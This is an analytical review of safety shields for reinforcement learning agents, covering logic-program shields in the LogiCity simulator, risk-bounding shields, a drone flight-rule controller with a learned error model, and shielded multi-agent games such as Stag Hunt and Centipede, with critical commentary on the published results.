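The experiments took place in LogiCity, a simulated grid city released in 2024 to test systems that combine neural networks with logic. The agent starts at a fixed cell and earns 1 point for reaching a fixed goal. It observes its coordinates and whether it is school time, which a coin toss determines at the start of each episode. At school time, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a rule or runs out of time.

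The safety program, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
% Probabilities from the policy
a0::action(left).   a1::action(right).   a2::action(up).
a3::action(down).   a4::action(stop).

% Sensors for the neighbouring cells (right, up and down are similar)
p0::other_agent(left).
m0::military_area(left).

% The cell that each move leads to
transition(left, left).   transition(right, right).
transition(up, up).       transition(down, down).

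unsafe_next :- action(A), transition(A, Cell), other_agent(Cell).
unsafe_next :- action(A), transition(A, Cell), military_area(Cell).
safe_next :- action(stop).
safe_next :- \+ unsafe_next.
```

The sign `\+` means `not`. An action is unsafe if it takes the agent into a cell that contains a pedestrian or belongs to a military zone. Any other action is safe.

Under the second-last rule, stopping is always safe. The rule is redundant, because the program lists no cell that stopping leads to. It can't derive `unsafe_next` for an agent that stops, so negation as failure already makes stopping safe. But stating the rule makes the assumption visible. The assumption is convenient for a shield, which always has a safe action as long as the base policy gives stopping some probability. On a real road the assumption is often wrong, for instance on a motorway or a level crossing.

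The program represents the five actions as separate probabilistic facts, not as an annotated disjunction. This causes no errors when the program evaluates one action at a time, with a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for the others.

Ascari and colleagues define four options by hand, each taking the agent to the next intersection in a different direction. They assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free, so the program rates every step as either 0 or 1. An option's safety is therefore the probability of completing it without breaking a rule.

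### Two maps

The large map has 43 by 43 cells. A military zone four rows deep and 29 columns wide blocks the direct route to the goal, so the agent must take a long detour. At school time it must also avoid eight pedestrians. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells, three pedestrians and no military zone. On this map the agent has inertia, meaning that at each step it repeats its previous action instead of the one it has chosen with probability 0.3.

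Ascari and colleagues compared option shielding with five other agents, all trained with PPO for 500,000 steps and ten random seeds:

- an agent that chooses single actions, without a shield
- the same agent with the one-step logic shield
- an agent that chooses options, without a shield
- an agent that chooses options and loses points for each violation
- an agent that chooses options and receives a penalty whose size adjusts during training until violations are rare enough (the Lagrangian method)

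On the stochastic map, all the agents learned an almost optimal route to the goal. With a pretrained critic, option shielding had 98 per cent fewer violations during training than the one-step shield, and 99 per cent fewer than either the Lagrangian method or the fixed penalty. With a critic learned online, it had 75 per cent fewer than the one-step shield, 80 per cent fewer than the Lagrangian method and 79 per cent fewer than the fixed penalty. The online figures imply that the one-step shield had only 16 to 20 per cent fewer violations than the two penalty methods.

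One-step shielding did so little here because the safety program leaves out the agent's inertia. Suppose the agent is moving up and there is a pedestrian in the next cell. The program gives stopping a safety of 1, but an agent that chooses to stop still has a 0.3 probability of carrying on and hitting the pedestrian. The rule about stopping is correct only for the action the agent carries out, which may differ from the one it chooses. Adding inertia to the program would fix this error. The option shield reduces the problem without a new rule by keeping the agent out of the street with the pedestrians.

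On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent that chose single actions without a shield also failed, so the shield was not the cause. When the reward comes only at the end of a long detour, an agent is very unlikely to find it by taking random single steps, and much more likely to find it by moving from intersection to intersection. The agent that chose options without any safety measure solved the task, as did the Lagrangian one, so the success on this map came from the options, and the shield made it safer. With a pretrained critic, there were almost no violations. With a critic learned online, there were 87 per cent fewer violations than without a shield and 83 per cent fewer than with the Lagrangian method.

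On the large map, Ascari and colleagues tried six fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 1 point per violation, and the agents earned no reward with any of them. The agents probably learned to avoid the dangerous streets before they found the goal. In the tuning runs for the adjusting penalty, agents using the chosen setting solved the task but averaged 773 violations, while those using the settings with the fewest violations, around 200, earned no reward.

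The near-zero violation counts for the pretrained critic need some caution because they apparently leave out any violations that occurred while its training data was collected. The critic learns that a street is dangerous from data in which an agent has driven into the danger. A developer with a good simulator can accept violations during data collection. For an agent that has to learn on real streets, the online version is the relevant one, and it still broke rules. Judging by the tuning runs, its 83 per cent reduction on the large map leaves about 130 violations.

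Learning the critic takes little computing time. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the large map took 182 seconds with the one-step shield, 156 seconds with a neural critic learned online, and 104 seconds with a pretrained one.

The critic also transfers less well than the rules. It takes only coordinates and school time as input, so what it learns applies to one map with pedestrians in the usual places. If the school moves to another street, the critic has to learn again, even though the logic program remains correct. Until then, it could raise the probability of the dangerous option. Ascari and colleagues name the hand-made options and single simulator as limits, and suggest testing the method in more realistic driving simulators.

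Option shielding also looks ahead only to the end of the current option, so a safe option can lead to an intersection where every next option is dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues showed how much the horizon can matter in a test with a different kind of shield. Their agent chooses between two roads at the start, one safe and one risky but more rewarding, and then follows its road for 100 steps. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes ended badly, the same as with no shield. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes ended badly.

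### Shields that use a model of the environment

Another group of shields is designed to limit the total risk over an episode. Most of them require more information about the environment than a logic shield does, and they differ in how much they require and what they guarantee.

An early example is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* by Jansen and colleagues (2020). According to Ascari and colleagues, this shield uses probabilistic model checking, a verification technique, to compare actions by their probability of leading to an unsafe state later. Unlike a one-step shield, it would therefore detect the danger at the green light. Yang and colleagues say it requires a full model of the environment, including the transition probabilities.

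Even with a perfect model, comparing actions one at a time does not limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues examine the δ-shield, which blocks an action if it raises the probability of eventual disaster too far above the lowest achievable level. In their example, that lowest level is 0.1, and the agent can take an extra risk at two points. Either risk alone raises the total to 0.19, and both raise it to 0.271. A shield that allows a rise to 0.19 at each point permits both, because at the second point it no longer counts the first risk.

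A shield with memory can keep count, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. In their example, the total risk may be at most 0.5, and the agent has an equal chance of entering either of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a deadly one. A policy that would take the deadly door in only one room has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that would take it in both has a total risk of 1. When the agent tries to take the deadly door in the first room, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the second. Blocking the door would interfere with an acceptable policy, while allowing it could permit an unacceptable one.

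The new shield is designed to guarantee that total risk stays within a set limit. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through choices the agent has tried to make and permits each one if the worst possible total risk stays within the limit. This approach requires an exact model. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 0.2, a reckless agent crashed with probability 0.24. A version of the δ-shield permitted everything, so the crash probability did not change. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk prevented all crashes but permitted only 21 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield, built up while the agent was acting, permitted 54 per cent and kept the probability of a crash at 0.16.

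In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the exact model with one learned from samples. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and compute, for each transition probability, a range that contains it with high confidence. The agent receives a risk budget, which it divides among the possible outcomes at each step. With a budget of 0.1 and two equally likely outcomes, it could assign 0.02 to one and 0.18 to the other, for an average of 0.1, as long as each amount covers the unavoidable risk from there. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges, so the total risk stays within the budget during and after training, at the 95 per cent confidence level used in the experiments.

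This method needs a lot of data. The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and in one version of Pacman, no shield could meet the safety limit when there were too few samples. The samples must also show which transitions are possible, unless the designer already knows this. Using the best single estimate of each probability instead of a range gave good rewards, but it often broke the safety limit with small and medium samples.

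Collecting these samples must also be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning, and recompute the shield after every 1,000 episodes. Their method requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. In one test, an agent collected points near a gravity well. Without a shield, the trained agent crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in about 4 per cent, roughly the same as with a shield based on the true probabilities. However, the adaptive shield doesn't add up past risks, so it doesn't limit the total.

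Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model of the environment. Their agent has a budget for costs, such as one point for each moment above a speed limit, and a critic that learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's plans exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. They prove that

$$\text{expected cost}\ \le\ \text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

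where Δ is the critic's largest error in any situation and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, compared with budgets of 5 and 10 in the experiments. Nobody can measure the largest error in an environment with unlimited states, so the bound is hard to use as a certificate. It also limits only the average cost, and an average of 5 is compatible with rare episodes that cost 500. In six simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, the agent stayed within its budget almost throughout, though in some tasks it earned less reward than less careful methods.

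| Shield | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| One-step logic shield (Yang and colleagues) | Safety rules and sensors | The next step is never less safe than without the shield, according to the program |
| Option shielding (Ascari and colleagues) | Safety rules, sensors, ready-made options and experience | The same for a whole option if its safety is known exactly; nothing for a critic with errors |
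| Shield built from past choices (Heck and colleagues) | An exact model | Total risk stays within a set limit |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Many samples of every action in every state | Total risk stays within a set limit, with a chosen level of confidence |
| Adaptive shield (Brorholt and colleagues) | A list of the possible transitions, and experience | No limit on total risk |
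| ProSh (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Experience, with a cost for each step | Expected cost stays within the budget plus a margin for the critic's error |

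## Traffic rules for a drone

Traffic rules often refer to quantities, such as a minimum distance from a building or a maximum speed over a road. The programs for the games and the simulated city contain only true-or-false statements. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) wrote flight rules as a program that handles both quantities and true-or-false statements, and used it to steer a small physical quadcopter. They call the program the drone's constitution.

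For each place and speed, this program computes the probability that the drone would comply with the rules there. A planner uses these probabilities to choose a route. Unlike a shield, the program doesn't change the probabilities of individual actions.

### Distances and speeds as facts

A hybrid program contains ordinary probabilistic facts and also lines like this one:

```
distance(x, yellow) ~ normal(1.0, 0.2).
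```

It gives the distance from location x to the nearest yellow block as a normal distribution with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A rule can compare the distance with a limit, as in `distance(x, yellow) > 0.1`.

*Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) extends the distribution semantics to such programs. A possible world contains a value for every quantity as well as a truth value for every probabilistic fact. The values determine which comparisons are true, and the rules then work as they do in ProbLog.

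All comparisons in a world use the same value, so they can't contradict each other. Suppose the speed is below 0.8 with probability 0.9 and below 0.5 with probability 0.6. Both comparisons hold with probability 0.6, because any speed below 0.5 is also below 0.8. Treating them as independent facts would give 0.54.

There are infinitely many worlds, so a computer can't add up their probabilities one by one. For a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the probability that a value lies above or below a limit. When no such formula exists, the software samples values and counts how often the comparison holds.

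### Three rules

The quadcopter flew between two landing pads in a testbed with coloured blocks. It had to avoid the space over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and slow down over green ones. The published program, without the lines that describe the drone's own errors, is:

```
% Environment and sensors
0.2::over(x, red).
distance(x, yellow) ~ normal(1.0, 0.2).
0.1::over(x, green).
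velocity(z) ~ normal(0.3, 0.1).

% Rules
rule_1(X) :- \+ over(X, red).
rule_2(X) :- distance(X, yellow) > 0.1.
rule_3(X, Z) :- \+ over(X, green); velocity(Z) < 0.8.

constitution(X, Z) :- rule_1(X), rule_2(X), rule_3(X, Z).
```

Here `x` is a location and `z` is a sensor measurement. The semicolon in the third rule means "or", so the drone complies if it isn't over a green block or if it flies slower than 0.8 metres per second.

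The first rule holds with probability 0.8. The second and third are almost certain to hold, because the expected distance is 4.5 standard deviations above the limit of 0.1 metres and the expected speed is five standard deviations below the speed limit. The probability of complying with all three is therefore about 0.80, and almost all of the risk comes from the red block.

If the mean speed rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the drone is below the limit with a probability of only 0.16.

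| Rule | Mean speed 0.3 | Mean speed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Not over red | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| More than 0.1 m from yellow | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not over green, or slower than 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The drop is small because the drone is probably not over a green block in the first place.

The program treats "over red" and "over green" as independent, so in 2 per cent of worlds the same point is over both a red and a green block. Real blocks can't overlap. An annotated disjunction would rule these worlds out and lower the result at the higher speed from 0.73 to 0.72.

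### Maps with errors

The numbers in the first three lines come from a map, and maps are never exact. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, doesn't record how accurately they placed each road or building. *StaR Maps* (Flade, Kohaut and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates many slightly different versions of a map. Each version shifts the features at random and can also rotate or stretch them. The probability for `over` at a given location is the share of versions in which that location lies inside a building. The mean and variance for `distance` are calculated from the location's distance to the nearest road in each version.

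*Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of drone routes over Paris, used 50 versions of the map, with a standard deviation of 3 metres for the shifts. The estimate for `over` is therefore always a multiple of 0.02, and a point with a 1 per cent chance of lying over an embassy would get a probability of exactly zero about 60 per cent of the time. Somebody also has to supply the 3-metre figure, and if the map's errors are larger than that, the program will be overconfident.

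In the quadcopter's testbed, an image segmentation network located the blocks, and the experimenters set the uncertainty of their positions by hand. Varying the positions of the detected blocks doesn't help if the network misses one altogether. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that uses probabilistic rules to assess landing sites for drones. It lists wrong predicates from failed segmentation as the system's main limitation.

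### Landscapes of permission

The controller builds on Probabilistic Mission Design, a method for combining rules from three parties (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2024, *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs*). Public authorities supply the law, the operator adds restrictions for the mission, and the manufacturer contributes limits and sensor data. The software evaluates the combined program at every point of a grid. This produces a map, called a landscape, of how likely the drone is to be within the rules at each point.

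In the example, the drone must be registered, weigh less than 25 kilograms and have enough charge to return. It must be over a park or near a road, and the operator must be able to see it. It counts as visible if it is less than 500 metres away in clear weather or less than 250 metres away in fog. With a 10 per cent chance of fog, a drone 400 metres away is therefore visible with probability 0.9.

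The same rules work in any city with a suitable map. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) applies one program unchanged to a city park, a bay, a road junction and a railway. But it is easy to write a program that means something odd. This one gives the change in battery charge per metre as `normal(-0.1, 0.2)`. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, flying charges the battery in 31 per cent of worlds. The program therefore gives the drone at least a 31 per cent chance of having enough charge to return, however far away it is.

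Many operators can't write logic programs, so Kohaut and colleagues had a language model do it. They gave DeepSeek an existing program as an example and asked it to translate plain-language descriptions of flight rules. One of the resulting programs produced a landscape for New York's Central Park. If a syntax error keeps a program from compiling, the error message can go back to the model for another attempt.

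Errors of meaning are harder to catch. The 2024 program requires the drone to be in a permitted place and within sight, while the 2025 program accepts either one. The difference comes from using a semicolon ("or") instead of a comma ("and"), and both programs compile. Kohaut and colleagues suggest training a specialised model to reduce such errors, but they didn't measure how often DeepSeek's translations were correct. The same problem arises when developers extract rules for software agents from written policy documents.

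### The drone's own errors

A landscape gives the probability of compliance for a drone that is exactly where it should be. Real drones drift off course, especially at high speed. To measure the drift, Kohaut and colleagues flew the quadcopter along set paths, including a figure of eight, and recorded its distance from the target position at each moment.

They then trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple bell curve into a more complicated distribution. Given the drone's speed, its heading and which of three controller settings it uses, the network outputs a distribution of position errors, which they call the drone's self-doubt. The errors grow with speed, and their direction changes with the heading.

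The controller averages compliance over these errors:

$$P_\theta(C\mid x)=E_{x'\sim\delta(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[P(C\mid x')\big]$$

C stands for compliance with all the rules, x for the planned position, and θ for the flight conditions. The positions x′ are where the drone might really be, according to the learned distribution δ. In practice, the computer samples these positions and takes the mean.

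Suppose a route passes 15 centimetres from a yellow block whose position we know exactly, and the rule requires more than 10 centimetres. A drone that followed the route exactly would be certain to comply. If its sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the probability of compliance is 0.99. With the same rule and map but a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the probability is only 0.69.

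### A rule as a price

The planner looks for the route τ with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost}(\tau)=\sum_{x\in\tau}\big(-\alpha\ln P_\theta(C\mid x)+\beta\,\text{time}(x)\big)$$

In the experiments, α was 2 and β was 1. The first term has the same logarithmic form as the safety loss that Yang and colleagues use in training, but here it affects the choice of route directly. If time is in seconds, each point on the route adds the following penalty:

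| Probability of compliance | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in seconds | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 4.61 | 9.21 | infinite |

The drone therefore weighs each rule against travel time, and will probably break a rule if that saves enough time. It is prevented only from violations that are certain to occur, and very few are, because of uncertain maps and position errors.

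Suppose a drone can take either a four-second route, with one point where the probability of compliance is 0.5, or a fully compliant six-second route. The first has a total cost of 4 + 1.39 = 5.39 and the second a cost of 6, so the planner always takes the first. A hard shield with a cut-off above 0.5 would always block it. With a probabilistic logic shield, the drone would take it a third of the time if the base policy had no preference between the two. The planner would choose the compliant route only if α were at least 2.9.

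The shield resembles the planner in that a strong preference in the base policy can outweigh a risk. But the shield chooses at random among the actions, whereas the planner always takes the route with the best score, so a small change in α can switch the planner from one route to another.

The penalty also doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. The formula combines all three rules into one probability, so a 20 per cent chance of flying over a no-fly zone adds the same penalty as a 20 per cent chance of speeding. As written, the formula depends on the grid spacing too. If the points are twice as close together, each step takes half the time but has the same penalty, so the total penalty for crossing a risky area doubles relative to the time saved.

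In earlier work on planning, *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024) described a clearance test that rejects a route if the average probability of a violation along it is too high. They noted that a long route can pass this test despite a bad stretch. Suppose a route has 100 points, 99 of them with a violation probability of 0.01 and one where a violation is certain. The average is only about 0.02, so the route passes if the threshold is 0.05. They therefore suggested a second threshold that removes any single step whose risk is too high, which brings back a hard limit. When a route fails, the software also tries other settings. In their example, a route that failed with a standard licence passed with a special one.

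The Paris study treats compliance as one goal alongside energy use, noise, radio reception and the risk of injuring people. The planner first produces routes that trade these goals off in different ways. The clearance test then checks each route's average probability of compliance, so a long route can still pass even if compliance is unlikely on one stretch.

### Forty-five flights

The testbed had three routes between the landing pads. The short one went through a narrow gap in the middle, the medium one had a speed limit, and the long one had no restrictions. Kohaut and colleagues compared their controller with Probabilistic Mission Design, which used the same rules and map but no model of the drone's errors. The drone made 15 flights with each method at each of three target speeds.

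| Target speed | Crashes without the error model | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 1.0 m/s | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All speeds | 11 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The baseline always took the short route, where at high speed the drone strayed from its path and hit the yellow blocks. The controller changed the route depending on the target speed. When the controller could also choose the speed, the drone flew fast at first, slowed down for the green blocks and then sped up again.

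The difference at 1.0 metre per second is far too large to be chance, although 15 flights without a crash can't show that the risk is zero. A true crash rate of 18 per cent would produce such a run about one time in 20. At 0.5 metres per second, the baseline's riskier route worked every time, so the controller's caution had no benefit in these flights.

The experiment supports the conclusion that correct rules and a good map are not enough if the planner ignores how accurately the drone can follow its route. It doesn't show that a learned error model is the best remedy. Kohaut and colleagues didn't test a wider safety margin around the yellow blocks, which might also have prevented the crashes. However, a margin wide enough for high speed could close the gap to a slow drone that fits through it.

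They also write that setting α to zero would turn their controller into the baseline. But according to the formula, that would remove the rules and leave only travel time. The baseline they describe had the same rules and the same α of 2, so it would instead result from an error model without any errors. If the baseline really flew with α at zero, the experiment compared rules with no rules, and we could learn less about the error model from the crashes.

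### From coloured blocks to a city

None of the flights tested compliance with aviation law. The coloured blocks stand in for legal zones, and the three rules are much simpler than any real regulation. The 2024 program for the European "open" category of low-risk flights is also a simplification. Kohaut and colleagues note that this category forbids flying over assemblies of people, but the program has no rule about this. The error model does not take wind as an input, so a drone that learned its errors in still air would underestimate them in gusts.

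A city also has other traffic, so the calculation speed matters. On a desktop computer, the original method took about 42 seconds to update a landscape of 40,000 points, so it was useful only before take-off. In *Right in Time* (2026), Kohaut, Flade and colleagues reduced this to about a tenth of a second. They wrote the rules in Resin, a language for data that arrive at different times, described in *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning* (2026). The software splits the calculation according to how often each input changes and stores the intermediate results. When a ship or another drone moves, the software recalculates only the parts that depend on that movement and reuses the results for roads and parks.

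Kohaut and colleagues tested this on a map of New York with recorded ship movements and simulated drones. The landscape covered about 64 square kilometres, so its points were roughly 40 metres apart. That is too coarse for some of the earlier rules, such as the one that allows flight within 5 metres of a minor road, because the whole permitted strip could fall between two rows of points. The New York program also permits flight within 35 metres of a primary road, so a separate rule permitting it within 15 metres has no effect.

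The drones in that program only have to keep 100 metres away from each other and from ships. *The Constitutional Filter* (2024) addresses the separate problem of predicting what other vehicles will do. It uses the same kind of program to track them, assuming that they mostly follow the rules. It learns how closely each vehicle follows them, and if a vehicle ignores the rules, it uses ordinary tracking instead.

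## Cooperation rules for agents playing games

In the games and simulations so far, only one agent was learning, and ghosts and pedestrians were part of its surroundings. When several agents learn at once, the best action for each depends on what the others do, and agents that each pursue their own reward can settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, tried to prevent this with probabilistic logic shields. They gave each agent its own ProbLog program, which reweights that agent's actions with the same formula as before. In these programs, `safe` means compliance with whatever norm the programmer has written down, such as "cooperate". (The results below come from the 2025 revision.)

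### The stag and the hare

In Stag Hunt, two players choose at the same moment whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them. The results that Chatterji and Acar report imply these payoffs for each player:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | −1 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The stag hunt has two such equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, but learning agents tend to end up in the second.

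Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain this with a threshold. With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner does the same exceeds 0.6. An untrained partner chooses at random, so hunting hare earns 2.5 on average and hunting stag only 2. Each agent therefore shifts towards hare, which makes hunting stag even less attractive to the other.

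A third equilibrium lies at the threshold. If both players hunt stag 60 per cent of the time, either choice earns 2.6, so neither player has a reason to change. This equilibrium is unstable because even a slight deviation makes one of the two choices better.

The first shield for this game has a single rule against hunting hare, `unsafe_next :- action(hare)`. The second is meant to hold the agents at the 60/40 mix:

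```
% Probabilities from the policy
a0::action(stag); a1::action(hare).

% Sensors
d0::sensor(stag_diff).
d1::sensor(hare_diff).

unsafe_next :- action(stag), sensor(stag_diff).
unsafe_next :- action(hare), sensor(hare_diff).
safe_next :- \+ unsafe_next.
```

The sensors measure the agent's own past behaviour. Each value is the difference between how often the agent should choose an action and how often it did so in its last 50 rounds.

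| Agents (trained with PPO) | Return per round | Probability of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Shield against hunting hare | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Shield for the 60/40 mix | 2.57 | 0.58 |

The 5.00 is weak evidence about learning, because the first shield leaves the agents only one action, hunting stag, and two players who always hunt stag always get 5. Chatterji and Acar prove that a programmer can write such a shield for any game and any choice of action.

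The 60/40 result would be more impressive, but the published rules can't explain it. If an agent has hunted stag in 45 of its last 50 rounds, or 90 per cent, the difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for stag and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for hare. With two actions, the differences are always equal once the agent has played 50 rounds. Both actions in this example have a safety of 0.7, so the shield leaves the policy unchanged. A sensor that counted only overuse would work, since it would give 0.3 for stag and 0 for hare. The software may have done something similar.

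### Shields for agents that learn values

The shielded policy gradient requires a policy network. Agents that use Q-learning have a network that estimates Q(s,a), the discounted reward they can expect after taking action a in state s, and they derive their policy from these estimates. For such agents, Chatterji and Acar propose probabilistic logic temporal-difference learning, which adds the safety loss to the usual error:

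$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=E\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2-\alpha\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)\Big]$$

The squared term compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A second version uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one.

The penalty can train the network only if a small change in the estimates changes the policy. This happens if the agent chooses actions using a softmax over its estimates. Under ε-greedy, the other common scheme, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random moves. A small change in the estimates usually doesn't change which action has the highest one, so the penalty gives the network no gradient to learn from.

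Chatterji and Acar prove that the method converges to the best policy the shield permits if the sensors are perfect, the agent stores its values in a table, and it tries every safe action in every state infinitely often. As with the policy gradient, perfect sensors make the penalty zero, so the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning restricted to safe actions. The proof also takes the maximum over safe actions only, whereas the formula above includes blocked actions, whose estimates the agent can't correct because it never tries them. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which the experiments used.

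In a preliminary test, a single agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the middle of the track. Shielded Q-learners were not significantly safer than unshielded ones, and nearly all scored above 0.9. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the task may have been too easy for the Q-learners to show a difference. With PPO, however, the shield raised safety from about 0.88 to nearly 1 within ten episodes.

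They then used both kinds of learner in Centipede, a game in which two players take turns and a shared pot grows each turn. A player who stops the game gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If nobody stops within 50 turns, they split the pot equally. On the last turn, stopping earns slightly more than continuing, so a partner who foresees this does better by stopping one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first turn. The shield's only rule is that stopping is unsafe.

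| Learner | Return without a shield | Return with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.35 | 100.50 |
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 34.62 | 100.50 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 1.73 | 100.50 |

Unshielded agents rarely discover the large pots. If both choose at random, they have a 1/4 chance of advancing from each stage to the next, and they reach the tenth about four times in a million episodes. Shielded agents play to the end from the first episode because continuing is the only action left to them. They all get exactly 100.50, as would a shielded agent that learned nothing.

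### A separate guarantee for each agent

Chatterji and Acar prove that a group of shielded agents is at least as safe as the same group without shields. This result follows from the proof for one agent and has the same limits. They also claim that the group becomes strictly safer whenever some agent's base policy breaks its rules. That claim is too strong, because their own 60/40 shield rates both actions equally unsafe and so leaves the policy unchanged.

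Some dangers also arise only from a combination of actions. Two robots can each pass through a narrow doorway safely, but not at the same moment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with cases where no agent can ensure safety by itself. Fixed permissions for each agent often exclude the best joint behaviour. For example, a rule that keeps one robot out of the doorway would prevent collisions but leave half the team unused. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a central shield for the whole group and split it into one for each agent. In Chatterji and Acar's method, a programmer writes each agent's program directly, which requires less knowledge of the environment, but the method does not check that the programs are compatible.

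### Hunting on a grid

Peysakhovich and Lerer also invented a spatial Stag Hunt, which Chatterji and Acar rebuilt with different rewards. Two agents move around a 5 by 5 grid that contains one stag and two plants. A plant is worth 2 points. If the agents step onto the stag together, each earns 10 points, but an agent that steps onto it alone loses 2. The stag stays still until an agent tries to hunt it, then reappears elsewhere.

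The strong shield has three rules:

```
go_towards_stag :- action(Dir), sensor(Dir).
stag_surrounded :- sensor(stag_near_self), sensor(stag_near_other).

unsafe_next :- \+ go_towards_stag, \+ sensor(stag_near_self).
unsafe_next :- \+ action(stay), sensor(stag_near_self),
               \+ sensor(stag_near_other).
unsafe_next :- \+ go_towards_stag, stag_surrounded.
safe_next :- \+ unsafe_next.
```

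An agent must walk towards the stag, wait beside it until the other agent arrives, and then hunt. The weak shield requires only that the agent hunt once both are beside the stag, and permits everything else. The table gives averages per 200-step episode.

| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Stags caught | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
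| Failed solo hunts | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Return | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |
| Safety according to the shield | – | 0.96 | 0.95 |

(The returns fit these counts only if each stag counts once per hunter, so 77.32 means about 39 successful hunts.)

The strong shield is practically a complete plan for the game. It never permits more than two moves at a time, so its high return mostly shows that the plan is good. The weak shield is better evidence that a rule can help agents learn to cooperate, because it applies only when both agents are next to the stag, and they had to find their own way there. Its results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.41 stags.

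The weak shield also shows that a high safety score doesn't guarantee safe behavior. Agents with this shield scored 0.96 even though they attempted more than twice as many solo hunts as unshielded agents, because none of the shield's rules defines hunting alone as unsafe. In the game, the extra stags easily make up for the points lost to solo hunts. If the penalty represented an injury, the agents would be getting hurt more often while complying almost perfectly. Even with the strong shield, which requires an agent to wait for its partner, solo hunts doubled.

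It is unclear whether the networks learned the norm or the shield just enforced it. By the published formulas, a network learns nothing in states where the shield permits only one action. But the 0.95 for the strong shield probably describes the base policy, because with perfect sensors the shielded policy should score exactly 1. That would mean the networks had learned most of the rules. The software may have penalised the base policy, as it perhaps did in Car Racing. Running the trained agents without their shields would test whether they learned the norm.

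### Groups in which only some agents have shields

A developer often controls only some of the agents in an environment. Chatterji and Acar studied this situation in a public goods game with five players. Each player either contributes their coins or keeps them. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor f, which varies between rounds around a mean μ, and divides the result equally among all five. Contributing increases the group's total wealth if f is above 1, but it increases the contributor's own wealth only if f is above 5.

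The number of agents with a shield that forced them to contribute ranged from zero to all five. When μ was between 1 and 5, more shields led to more cooperation and higher rewards. Part of the increase in cooperation is automatic, since three forced contributors out of five guarantee a cooperation rate of at least 60 per cent.

Comparing groups that shared different parts of their networks gives better evidence of influence. Agents in some groups shared nothing, some shared only the critic, which estimates future rewards, and some shared both the critic and the policy network. With the same number of shields, the groups that shared both networks cooperated at least as much as the others. In the spatial Stag Hunt with five agents, two shields were enough for these groups to cooperate clearly more than the others.

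When agents share a policy network, whatever the network learns from the shielded agents also changes how the unshielded ones act. This could be useful for a company that runs a whole fleet of agents, but it wouldn't help with agents from other developers, which have their own networks.

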